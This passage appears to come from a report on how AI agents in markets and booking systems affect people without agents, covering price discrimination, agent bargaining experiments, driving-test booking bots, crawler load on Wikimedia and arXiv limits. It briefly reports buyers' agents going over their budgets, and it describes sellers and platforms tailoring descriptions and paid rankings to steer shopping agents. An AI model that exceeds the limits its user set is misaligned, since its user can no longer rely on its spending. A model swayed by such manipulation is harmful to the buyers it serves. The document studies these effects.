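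If the platform hosts the high- and middle-quality products, both prices can rise. The assistant shows the middle product to some customers beside the better one and to others beside the cheap one. To win the second group, the middle product's seller would have to cut its price for both groups, and it may choose to give up those customers instead. In this model either every buyer uses AI or none does, so the results suggest how advertised prices could change but don't measure what happens to a minority who shop unaided.

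### When unaided buyers pay more

In the invented example, the fall in kettle prices depended on the shop charging everyone the same. Now suppose the shop can tell agents from people. It offers kettles to agents for $30 through a protocol and shows a price of $40 on its website.

| Invented case | Customers who compare | What they pay | What the others pay | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few compare | 20 | $30, at the rival | $40 | $1,600 |
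| Agents compare, one price for all | 60 | $30 | $30 | $1,000 |
| Agents compare and get their own price | 60 | $30 | $40 | $1,400 |

The separate price makes each of the 40 unaided customers pay $10 more, which the shop keeps. If the other 60 had been comparing prices by hand before agents existed, the shop would have charged $30 on its website, and the 40 would now be worse off than they were then. The people comparing prices would have kept the website price down for everyone, and the agent-only offer removes that protection.

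Shahidi and colleagues think agent-only storefronts may spread because they are fast and let sellers tailor information to each agent. They also expect some websites to offer one interface for agents and another for people. Both practices would make it easier to charge agents and people different prices, though neither requires it. Firms may also respond to agents by obscuring a product's true cost in more sophisticated ways, which could mislead unaided shoppers more easily than the agents they were designed to mislead.

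Private bargaining could also weaken the protection. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) suggests that agents could turn a market with a common price into many one-to-one negotiations whose results depend on bargaining power. A discount that one customer's agent negotiates privately does not lower the price for the next customer.

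Agents can also get to scarce goods first. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating a rental for the summer of 2027 in January 2026. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 families want holiday cottages in a town that has 20 at $800 a week and 30 at $1,200. If the families are equally quick, each has a 40% chance of a cheap cottage and pays $1,040 on average. If 20 families have agents that book all the cheap cottages early, the other 30 pay $1,200. Each family without an agent loses $160 on average, and each family with one gains $240. The losses and gains both total $4,800, so this is a pure transfer. Agents can cause it just by starting early, even if they don't coordinate.

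If everyone's agent searches at once, even the users may not gain much. In the September 2025 version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh left open whether the resulting congestion could cancel the benefit of easier searching. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When AI can write a tailored cover letter for almost nothing, employers receive many more letters and find it harder to pick the right person, which also affects applicants who wrote their letters without AI.

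### Do agents really compare offers?

Agents can push prices down only if they consider more than one offer, and in Microsoft's simulated market they often didn't. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A suitable order was worth twice the average price of its items, and an unsuitable one was worth nothing. The researchers measured the total value customers received minus what they paid.

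When the agents started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

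Agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and the third in very few. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the invented kettle example, a shop that could win agents' orders by replying quickly would have no reason to cut its price, and customers without agents would keep paying $40.

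This could be bad for sellers without agents, who are outsiders too. A builder who answers enquiries in the evening would lose nearly every job to competitors whose agents reply in seconds. That is an inference from the results, because every buyer and seller in the experiments had an agent. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more likely to wait. Bansal and colleagues suggest using the same software to study markets that mix people and agents.

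### Strong agents against weak ones

Other experiments test how much the quality of an agent matters. They measure inequality among people who have agents, and no outsiders take part.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model, with five different buyer budgets. Only the seller's agent had the estimated wholesale price.

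The seller's choice of model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. Against the weakest seller, GPT-3.5, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points, or $26 on a $1,000 product. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the choice of seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 points, or $149. Buying a better shopping agent may therefore do little for a customer. Some buyers' agents also broke their instructions by going over budget, and agents with generous budgets tended to settle too early.

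In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone. In the version with binding deals, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest at the time. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

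The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. If people can't spot a bad deal when they see all the results side by side, shoppers without an agent are unlikely to notice an offer that only agents can see.

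Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in Anthropic's market, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that telling it how patient to be had a large effect. Across 9,840 negotiations between buyers' and suppliers' agents, the patience setting accounted for 90% of the variation the study could explain in how the two sides divided the gains. The weakest models also accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with at most 0.6% for the better ones.

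Patience is one of the main advantages an agent may have over a person. Hadfield and Koh note that people often want a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are, and that it is easier to design an AI agent that way than to find such a person. A buyer whose washing machine has just broken can't easily pretend to be in no hurry. But if both sides choose stubborn agents, they may waste much of the possible gains. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the agents nearly always reached agreement in the end, but they lost 21% to 34% of the possible gains to delay.

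More capable agents may increase both total gains and inequality. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 bargaining games with over 30 models. As models became more capable, the players gained more in total, but the stronger agents also took more from the weaker ones.

Giving everyone the same model wouldn't remove these differences. In *Agentic Interactions*, Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for agents that bargained for them. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) attributes part of this variation to "machine fluency", or skill at telling an agent what one wants.

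Access to good agents may also depend on money and the platform. Shahidi and colleagues expect that some providers will offer a limited agent for free and a better one for a fee. If more computing power gets better results, an agent's price could rise with the value of the deal. A platform may supply its own agent and restrict those that customers bring from elsewhere. The platform's agent could steer customers towards products that earn the platform more.

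### People who bargain for themselves

An unaided buyer may have to bargain directly with a seller's agent. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with several language models in the same bargaining games. People and models earned similar totals, but the models made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted, while people made offers based on fairness that other people rejected more often. The two groups played separately, so the comparison doesn't show who would earn more if a person faced a model.

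*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) uses a design closer to the situation of a buyer without an agent. Participants bargain in real time with either another person or a GPT-based agent, alternating offers over up to three stages. In one version, the agent's earnings can affect another participant, which helps separate reactions to the AI from concern for whoever benefits. This design can measure how a person without an agent fares in a negotiation, but not how other customers' agents change the price before the negotiation starts.

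To measure what happens to people without an agent, an experiment needs to put them in the same market as people who have one. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) examines a related question, which is how the type of AI help (adviser, coach or delegate) affects whether people adopt it in negotiations among several parties.

### When an agent is worse than none

People without agents may sometimes do better than people with them. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI copies of people search an unlimited population for good matches, such as romantic partners. If people care about enough different qualities, small errors in the copies add up, and a person would do better meeting just two candidates in person.

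Shopping agents also have predictable weaknesses that other firms can exploit. Affonso cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. In Affonso's own simulation, a single AI agent, programmed with biases like those found in real models, makes all the purchases from six sellers, whose products differ in quality and have fixed prices. A platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' payments, while sellers decide how much to pay and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to influence the agent. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds.

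The table shows buyers' benefit, measured as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, averaged over 100 runs.

| Who learns to exploit the agent | Buyers' benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both learn, buyers lose more than twice the 17.4% they would lose if the two effects simply added up, because paid rankings let sellers of poor products buy the positions that the agent favours. When sellers learn alone, buyers gain. Affonso's explanation is that better sellers can afford to put more work into their descriptions, but the simulation's profit formula includes no cost for that work. A more likely reason is that persuasive descriptions work best near the top of the list, where a ranking by quality puts the best products.

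Affonso calls the combined effect "vertical tacit collusion" and says it requires no coordination. But the platform and sellers all see recent average payments and levels of manipulation, so they may be partly responding to each other. The extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together almost disappeared when the agent was unbiased.

The simulation probably overstates the danger. Its platform earns money only from sellers' payments and can't lose customers. The agent also has to buy something every time, even though the worst product costs 0.32 and is worth only 0.20. A real platform that kept selling such products would lose many customers.

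The simulation doesn't measure outsiders either, since one agent buys for everyone. Its closest approximation is a version in which customers override half of the agent's recommendations, which reduces the loss from 37.1% to 15.1%. A shopper with no agent might avoid the loss by reading past the top of the list, or might see the same paid ranking and choose just as badly.

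## Who pays when agents use up shared online services?

A learner driver in Britain who wants an earlier test has to find a cancelled slot. The learner might check the booking website twice a day, while a program can check it every second on behalf of a customer who wants the slot or a reseller.

Some learner drivers in Britain have paid up to £500 for a driving test that officially costs £62. Automated traffic has raised Wikipedia's running costs, and a surge in papers written with AI tools led arXiv, a website where researchers share their work, to limit everyone's submissions. Most of this harm comes from speed and volume. Few of the programs involved seem to be AI agents, and the clearest case of coordination is driving schools swapping test slots among learners.

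### How programs reach a service

An application programming interface (API) is a set of requests that a service answers if a program sends them in the right form. A program could request every free appointment in Leeds in March and receive a list of dates, without the menus and pictures that a person sees. Shopping agents use protocols that build on APIs.

Programs also use online services that have no public API, by opening the ordinary web page and filling in the form. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs Britain's driving tests, has had this problem for years. DVSA's *How we’re dealing with bots and the reselling of driving tests* (2023) describes bots as programs that do specific tasks online and mimic people.

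A service can handle only so many requests at once. It may queue them and answer them in order of arrival. It may also set a rate limit, which caps how many requests each user can send in a given time, and refuse the rest. One example limit in Wikimedia Phabricator's *What layers of the MediaWiki traffic stack involve rate limiting?* is 5,000 requests an hour, so a program that checks for appointments every second would stay within it, at 3,600 requests an hour.

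Rate limits usually apply to an account, an access key or an internet address, so someone with fifty accounts can get fifty times the allowance. Programs that each limit their own requests can also send too many in total. Bharath (2026) told arXiv's support forum that arXiv was refusing requests from software for reviewing scientific papers, although each copy waited three or four seconds between requests. The refusals came when several copies ran at once. Four copies that each wait four seconds send a combined average of one request per second.

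Other users notice when rate limits fail. In June 2026, Maltzan told users that arXiv's API had been slow for several days and had returned more errors (*Rate limit issue*, 2026). arXiv had seen extra traffic at those times and limited it.

### The race for one cancelled appointment

Suppose someone cancels a driving test at a random moment. A learner checks the website every 12 hours, and a program checks it every second. On average, the program would find the slot after half a second and the learner after six hours.

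The learner gets the slot only by happening to check before the program's next check. That next check is half a second away on average, while the learner's could fall anywhere in the next 43,200 seconds:

learner's chance = 0.5 / 43,200 = 1 in 86,400

A stricter rate limit would slow the program down, but it wouldn't help the learner much.

| How often the program checks | Requests per day | Learner's chance of seeing the slot first |
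|---|---|---|
| Every second | 86,400 | 1 in 86,400 |
| Every minute | 1,440 | 1 in 1,440 |
| Every ten minutes | 144 | 1 in 144 |
| Every hour | 24 | 1 in 24 |
| Twice a day | 2 | 1 in 2 |

Rate limits protect servers well but do little to protect slower people. Limiting the program to one check every ten minutes removes more than 99% of its traffic, yet the learner still loses 143 times out of 144.

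If ten customers each have a program that checks every second, the server gets 864,000 requests a day for a single slot, and the learner's chance falls to about 1 in 475,000. If the ten programs coordinated, one could do the checking and pass the slot to whichever customer needed it most. This would cut the server's load by 90% but barely help the learner, whose chance would return to 1 in 86,400. Even one program checks much faster than the learner can.

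Coordination does more harm if the programs stop returning slots to the public system, as in the clinic where agents passed cancelled appointments to one another. A learner then cannot get those slots, even by checking every second.

A service can make speed irrelevant by keeping a waiting list or drawing lots. If it held each cancelled slot for a day and then picked a name at random, a learner competing with ten people who use programs would have a one-in-eleven chance. But a reseller could enter the draw under a hundred names, so the service would have to check people's identities.

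### Driving tests at eight times the price

Britain's shortage of driving tests began with the pandemic, not with bots. According to *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, the pandemic prevented 1.1 million tests, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency has struggled to recruit examiners since. The average wait rose from just over five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025. Only 5% of slots in the booking system were still free. The weekday fee has been £62 since 2009, though a test costs £86 to provide. Because slots are scarce and the fee is low, a reseller can book them first and sell them at a profit.

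About 31% of people who answered a DVSA survey had used a third party to book a driving test, and some had paid up to £500. At that price, the £438 above the official fee is mostly a transfer from the learner to the reseller, since the test takes place either way. But scarcity also led some learners to book before they were ready. If they fail, they need another test, and everyone else waits longer.

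Traffic on DVSA's driving test booking site grew fivefold between September 2024 and September 2025, and the National Audit Office reports that bots made the 18-year-old system unstable and left few tests for human users. Nobody seems to know how many tests the bots took, and a minister said in a November 2023 answer, published by Parallel Parliament, that DVSA didn't hold that number. The bots look like simple scripts that compete for the same slots, although no official account describes their code.

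In 2024, instructors, driving schools and other businesses swapped 327,000 tests between learners, equal to about a sixth of the 1.96 million tests that DVSA provided in 2024–25, though some tests may have been swapped more than once. This coordination works like the agents' swaps in the invented clinic. An instructor whose pupil isn't ready can give the slot to one who is, which avoids wasting a test, but a learner without an instructor in the system never sees that slot. The National Audit Office also found that some learners' licence details had been used for far more bookings and swaps than normal, and DVSA closed 880 business accounts in nine months.

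### What happened when Britain changed the rules

Britain changed its booking rules in stages in 2026. DVSA's *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service* gives the dates:

- From 31 March, DVSA limited how many times anyone could change or swap a test.
- From 12 May, only learners could book or change their own tests.
- From 9 June, learners could move a test only to a nearby centre.

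DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) traces the learner-only rule to regulations made that year. The ban on bots comes from the booking service's terms and conditions. By 12 June, DVSA had suspended 4,034 booking accounts for a year, cancelled 450 tests and got 17 apps removed from Apple's and Google's stores, according to agency figures relayed by the driving school driveJohnson's in *DVSA announces major crackdown on driving test booking misuse across UK* (2026).

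The early results in DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) are mixed:

| Measure | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test centres showing a 24-week wait | 182 | 143 |
| Slots still free to book | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Time until at least 10% of a week's slots are free | 22.1 weeks | 20.7 weeks |
| Median time between booking and taking a test | 9.0 weeks | 11.1 weeks |

More slots were open to everyone, but the typical learner who got one waited two weeks longer. DVSA expected the longer wait because the rules had ended the unofficial ways of getting an earlier test. People who used to pay a reseller or rely on an instructor's swaps probably lost their short waits, while people who booked for themselves had more slots to choose from.

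The rules were only part of the reason for the extra slots. DVSA's *New driving test booking service* (2026) acknowledges that a better booking system doesn't create more tests. The agency also had 157 more full-time-equivalent examiners in July than a year earlier, and it carried out a record 197,295 tests that month. In October, Jervis's *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* (2026) reported that examiners had conducted about 2.16 million tests in a year, 18% more than in 2024–25. Waits would therefore probably have fallen even if the bots had stayed.

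### Visas, concerts and restaurant tables

Visa applicants face similar competition. In March 2025 the US Embassy in India cancelled about 2,000 appointments that it said bots had made, according to The Week's *Cancelling about 2 000 visa appointments made by bots* (2025). The American Bazaar reported that the wait for a visitor visa was more than six months and that a faster slot cost ₹30,000 or more, roughly $350. The embassy blamed "agents and fixers", meaning human middlemen. It didn't report whether their bots worked together.

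The evidence from Turkey is weaker. In Daily Sabah's *Top tourism body says Turkish applicants shut out of Schengen system*, an industry leader alleges that bots capture appointments for European visas and that urgent ones resell for up to €1,000. The travel trade has an interest in the dispute because it loses business when its customers can't get visas. Germany's embassy has responded with a waiting list that it says prevents companies from reserving in bulk, according to Turkish Minute's *Schengen countries respond to claims bots feed Turkey’s visa appointment black market*.

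Resellers also use bots to buy concert tickets, and lawmakers acted against those bots earlier. The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get around a ticket seller's security measures or purchase limits. The Federal Trade Commission didn't bring its first cases under the act until January 2021. Three New York brokers agreed to penalties of $31 million, but paid only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. In 2018, Britain made it an offence to use software to buy more tickets than the seller allows in order to profit from them. Such bans are hard to enforce because bot operators have a strong incentive to hide.

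A New York State law that took effect in February 2025 takes a different approach, prohibiting websites from offering a restaurant's reservations without the restaurant's written permission. Inspectors can enforce it without proving that anyone used a bot, because resellers have to advertise. The law does not cover a diner whose own AI assistant reserves ten tables and cancels nine.

### When programs only want to read

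A program can impose costs without taking anything that another person wanted. Bandwidth use at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has grown 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. The foundation attributed much of the increase to programs collecting images to train AI models, according to Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost (2025).

Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, explain why these visits cost so much. When many people read the same article, Wikimedia can serve them a saved copy from a nearby computer. Crawlers (programs that work through a site page by page) also open pages that hardly anyone reads, and those requests have to go to a main data centre. Bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. If the two figures are comparable, a bot's page view generates about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic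 as a person's:

(65 / 35) / (35 / 65) ≈ 3.4

Wikimedia's donors pay for the extra capacity that crawlers use, and its staff spend time dealing with bots when they could be working on the site. Readers could also be affected, because the crawlers use up capacity that Wikimedia keeps for sudden surges in traffic, such as when a new pope is announced.

These crawlers are numerous, but Petrillo and Müller describe almost no coordination among them. Several teams at one company may each download the same data because none knows about the others. If they shared one copy, Wikimedia's costs would fall. Crawlers that gather training data are also ordinary data-collection programs rather than AI agents, even when AI companies run them.

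Smaller projects have fewer ways to respond. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that many open-source software projects are struggling with the load from AI crawlers. Some companies have sued over crawling, but these projects generally can't.

### The costs of keeping bots out

Defences against bots put a further burden on people. If a website with a million visitors a day made each one solve a ten-second puzzle to prove they were human, the visitors would spend about 2,800 hours a day on puzzles. The delay matters little to a program that can solve the puzzle, so the test may burden people more than bots.

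Identity checks can also catch the wrong people. DVSA's *New driving test booking rules* reports that the agency suspended 1,178 driving licence numbers from online booking after detecting unusual activity. Those learners now have to phone. Some may have broken the rules, but others may only have trusted an app with their details. According to driveJohnson's, learners who lose a test in the crackdown don't get a refund.

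Closing an interface also ends its good uses. Instructors can no longer see which test slots are available, and several complained to DVSA that they can't help pupils plan. DVSA has no current plans to restore even a view-only service. Learners who struggle to manage a booking have also lost help, although DVSA intends to let some of them appoint someone to manage it for them.

Wikimedia has tried to keep its interfaces open by asking programs to identify themselves. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* reproduces the March 2026 announcement of the limits, made when about a third of API requests were unidentified. Unidentified requests get a low limit, identified ones get a higher limit, and approved volunteer bots are exempt. Most of the burden falls on programs, with little effect on readers. The limits still create work for volunteers who write small tools, and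 Petrillo and Müller warn that anyone can fake an identity.

### A limit of two papers a month

arXiv chose to limit everyone. Its moderators are volunteers who check papers before the site publishes them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the latest month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. There used to be a practical limit on how quickly people could write papers, and AI tools have weakened it. Since 1 October 2026, each person has been able to submit only two papers a month.

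Researchers submitted more papers because writing became easier. Nothing suggests that their tools coordinated, or even that most of the tools were agents. A careful researcher who writes three papers in a busy month without AI now has to wait because other people write faster.

The limit had no obvious effect in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. Doubling in two years means growing about 3% a month, so growth hadn't slowed. One month is too short to judge by, but the rule applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors on large teams can take turns, as the astronomy blog telescoper (2026) points out. A team of four could submit eight papers a month, compared with two for someone working alone.

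Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's limit on submissions ties the pace of science to the time its volunteers can spare, and that even rejected papers count towards the limit. These are real drawbacks, but without a limit, the backlog delays every paper, including those by people who submit one a year. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

An email address from a reputable institution used to be enough for a first submission to arXiv. Since 21 January 2026, first-time authors have also needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The rule targets fraudulent papers, but it is hardest on honest researchers who don't know anyone to ask.

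### What AI agents could change

Someone who wanted a booking bot in 2023 had to write one or pay for one, and a script can stop working when the website changes. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) describes agents that read a service's documentation, write their own code, handle rate limits and try another approach when something fails. Anyone with such an agent could get a custom bot by asking for it. The paper treats account forms and codes sent to a phone as barriers that keep agents from taking part in markets, but they are also part of a booking office's defence against bots.

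Wider access to agents would help people who can't afford a reseller. But if every learner had an agent checking every second, nobody would have an advantage, and the server would have to handle billions of requests a day.

None of the official accounts of driving tests, visas or Wikimedia measures harm from AI agents coordinating with one another. Booking records could show whether agents pass slots among their own users. If they did, cancelled slots would be rebooked within a second by another customer of the same provider far more often than open competition could explain. To measure the harm to outsiders, investigators would also need to know how outsiders fared when agents could check for slots quickly but couldn't pass them on.

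Britain's new driving-test rules allow a rough check on whether swapping by businesses kept other learners out. The limit on changes and swaps took effect six weeks before the ban on booking for other people, and DVSA now publishes figures for each test centre. If swapping did keep learners out, centres where businesses used to swap many tests should have gained more free slots than other centres in those six weeks. The comparison would be imperfect because the limit also restricts learners who use a fast program to keep moving their own test to an earlier date.

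## Who could speak for people outside a protocol?

A delivery company's agents and a city's traffic computer could agree to send vans down a quiet street every night without first asking the residents, who would hear the vans. Each resident could have an agent to object or bargain on their behalf, or a board could limit what the company and the city may agree to.

Agents can already speak for absent people, though not reliably. In an experiment with 746 people, participants preferred being represented by an agent to leaving the decision to a single AI, but they liked speaking for themselves best. Cheap agents might also let outsiders bargain over the harm they suffer. But depending on who holds the legal rights, outsiders could end up paying to avoid that harm, such as residents paying for quiet they used to have for free.

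### Who has a claim to be heard?

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". In 1970, the political scientist Robert Dahl discussed a modern version, under which everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to participate in that government. He also saw that it could go too far. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

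The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle may include almost everyone. Suppose the city sends the vans down Elm Street. Only Elm Street's residents seem to be affected, but if the city had chosen Oak Street, Oak Street's residents would have been affected instead. Because the decision determines who is affected, we can't use who is affected to choose who makes the decision. Goodin proposed including everyone who might be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He accepted that this would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since that is impossible in practice, he suggested international law that would compensate people for the effects of other countries' decisions.

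Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, adds that including people who turn out to be unaffected does no harm, because if they vote only on their interests, they will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Assuming random votes is risky for a protocol, because a company could offer people with no stake in a street a small discount to vote for its vans.

Other versions of the principle are narrower. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren 2017) describes the underlying intuition as wanting a say in decisions that significantly affect one's life. The rival all-subjected principle gives a claim only to people whom an authority commands. A pedestrian who has to obey a traffic signal would qualify, but a shopper who pays a price that two agents have kept high would not, because nobody ordered the shopper to buy. Influence could also depend on how much a person has at stake.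 Fung and Gray give the example of parent–teacher associations, which are open to a school's parents but not to the whole neighbourhood. Instead of a vote, people could have a right to speak, or decision makers could have a duty to review how their plans affect others.

Warren's test seems the most useful for protocols, as long as it adds up small losses. A 20-second delay is trivial, but a commuter who has one on 500 trips a year loses almost three hours. The all-subjected principle is too narrow because it excludes everyone harmed through prices.

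### Do higher prices count as a harm?

Economists distinguish between harms that work only through prices, which they call pecuniary externalities, and harms that use up a resource. The blog post *externalities primer* (2012) gives the example of two people bidding for a house. The loser's bids make the winner pay more, but the seller receives the extra money, and the house still goes to the person who values it most. Vans at night, by contrast, use up the street's quiet, and the residents' lost sleep is not income for anyone.

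By this reasoning, society as a whole loses nothing when a shopper pays more because other people's agents want the same kettle. The reasoning doesn't extend to collusion, even though the overcharge also goes to the sellers, because it assumes that sellers can't control the price. *Achieving Economic Efficiency in Spite of Market Failures* (Pruzhansky, 2012) sets out the standard view that the power to hold prices above the competitive level is itself a market failure and generally harms consumers. In the laboratory market, monopoly prices cost buyers more than the sellers gained, because some people stopped buying. The auction causes no such loss, because somebody buys the house either way.

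The distinction therefore doesn't excuse collusion. It also leaves out fairness. When agents booked all the cheap holiday cottages early, the families without agents lost exactly as much as the families with agents gained, but they could still object that they never had a chance. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that even without collusion, price changes can make an economy less efficient if people lack information or can't insure themselves against losses.

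### Why can't outsiders just join?

The simplest answer is for outsiders to get their own agents. That works for people who can afford one, are willing to use it and have something to gain from the protocol.

Even then, the agent may be unable to take part. Chopra (2025), in *Levels of Agentic Coordination*, points out that agents using Google's Agent2Agent protocol can coordinate with one another but not with agents built on other systems. Chopra proposes a universal protocol to connect them. But a compatible agent may still not be invited, like the connected car that the club left out in the traffic-light example.

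Some people can't use an agent properly. A person with dementia may be unable to tell it what to do or notice its mistakes, and a child crossing a road has no agent. Goodin notes that societies appoint guardians for people who can't act for themselves. A good guardian has to know the person's interests and be willing to put them first, which is why the job usually goes to family or close friends.

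Other people refuse to join on principle. An agent that books medical appointments needs information about its user's health, and some patients won't share that with a software company. If the clinic makes patients who don't join wait longer, they can keep that information private only by accepting a later appointment.

The members' agents can't be expected to look after these people. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) argues that an agent must put its user's interests first, and should cooperate with other agents only when they all benefit. Most users would want that, but it means outsiders need a representative of their own.

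### Four kinds of representative

The table compares four possible designs.

| Representative | Who instructs it | How it learns what people want | What it can do | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy agent for each person | That person or a guardian | Interviews, past choices and corrections | Make and accept offers | Its supplier, by favouring companies that pay |
| A public agent for a group | A council, court or residents' association | Surveys, complaints and records | Object, or bargain for the whole group | Whoever funds it, or the group's loudest members |
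| A human board, elected or appointed | Voters or a public authority | Hearings and research | Approve or change the protocol's rules | Companies that supply its experts or set its agenda |
| A mediator that counts outsiders' losses | A law or the protocol's rules | Measured waits, prices and refusals | Reject or change a deal before it takes effect | Whoever chooses what it measures |

A public agent can protect people who never sign up, including passers-by and those who refuse to use AI. Its main difficulty is that members of a group want different things. Someone who walks at 0.8 metres a second needs 25 seconds to cross a 20-metre road, about eight seconds more than a pedestrian at the usual pace. An agent told to minimise pedestrians' average wait might accept frequent crossings that are too short for the slower person. Its instructions would also need to include minimum guarantees,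 such as enough time for slower people to cross.

A human board can't review individual deals, because a busy junction handles more than one vehicle a second. It could decide how long pedestrians may have to wait, or whether agents may pass cancelled appointments to one another. As Goodin's point about agendas suggests, a board that can only vote on a company's proposals can't raise a problem the company would rather ignore. Choosing members is also difficult when the people affected change from day to day. The board could draw residents by lot, as citizens' assemblies do, but such assemblies are slow and expensive.

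A mediator could be part of the software that approves requests. It would count the harm a whole deal does to outsiders, just as the reward makes a car count the delay it causes. It would have rejected the three cars' plan at the traffic light, which delayed other cars by far more time than it saved.

The invented clinic is a harder case. When the agents there filled two wasted slots, their users gained three appointments and the outsiders lost one. A mediator that adds up gains and losses would approve, because two more people see a doctor. A mediator forbidden to leave outsiders worse off would make the agents return one slot, leaving their users with seven appointments and the outsiders with five. Choosing between these rules is a political decision, so a mediator would work best under a board or legislature that makes the choice openly.

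### Can an agent vote for someone who is absent?

Most experiments on representing absent people involve votes or policy debates. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested whether language models could fill in ballots for people who don't vote. The researchers described real voters to the models, using survey answers about their backgrounds and opinions, and compared the models' ballots with the ones those voters had cast. The data came from three US national elections and a 2023 vote on local projects in Aarau, Switzerland.

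The AI ballots matched the real ones 84.5% of the time in the US elections, where voters chose between two options. In the Aarau vote, which had a long list of projects, the match was only 5.7% on a measure that compares how two ballots rank each pair of options.

The group results were much closer, with about 70% agreement on the same measure when the votes were counted by proportional methods such as equal shares. Equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters and spends each person's share only on projects that person supports. Agreement was considerably lower when the money went to the most popular projects. Many individual errors seem to cancel out in a proportional count. This is good for the town but doesn't help a person whose proxy agent requests the wrong thing in a private deal.

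The AI ballots helped more when they stood in for people likely to abstain than for voters chosen at random. But the researchers had told the models which kinds of project each person preferred, and removing this information reduced the models' accuracy the most. Such information is unlikely to be available for a driver who happens to pass a junction.

Some abstainers also don't want a substitute to vote for them. The researchers identified likely abstainers by their weak digital skills, low political engagement or distrust of institutions. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025), which summarises this work, acknowledges that people may have legitimate reasons to abstain and that abstaining can send a powerful message. An AI ballot cast for someone who distrusts the system would hide that message.

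### Agents that debate while their users are away

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, studied a public website where agents debate on behalf of their users. It works as follows:

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views.
2. It regularly looks for new debates and joins those it judges it knows enough about.
3. It writes an opinion for its user and may propose a statement for the whole group.
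4. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and a voting rule picks the winner.
5. The user can change the agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time. A weekly email points out an action that may have misrepresented the user.

The agents tended to write similar opinions. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opinions written from an agent's notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, but it suggests that agents fill in missing information about their users with the underlying model's views.

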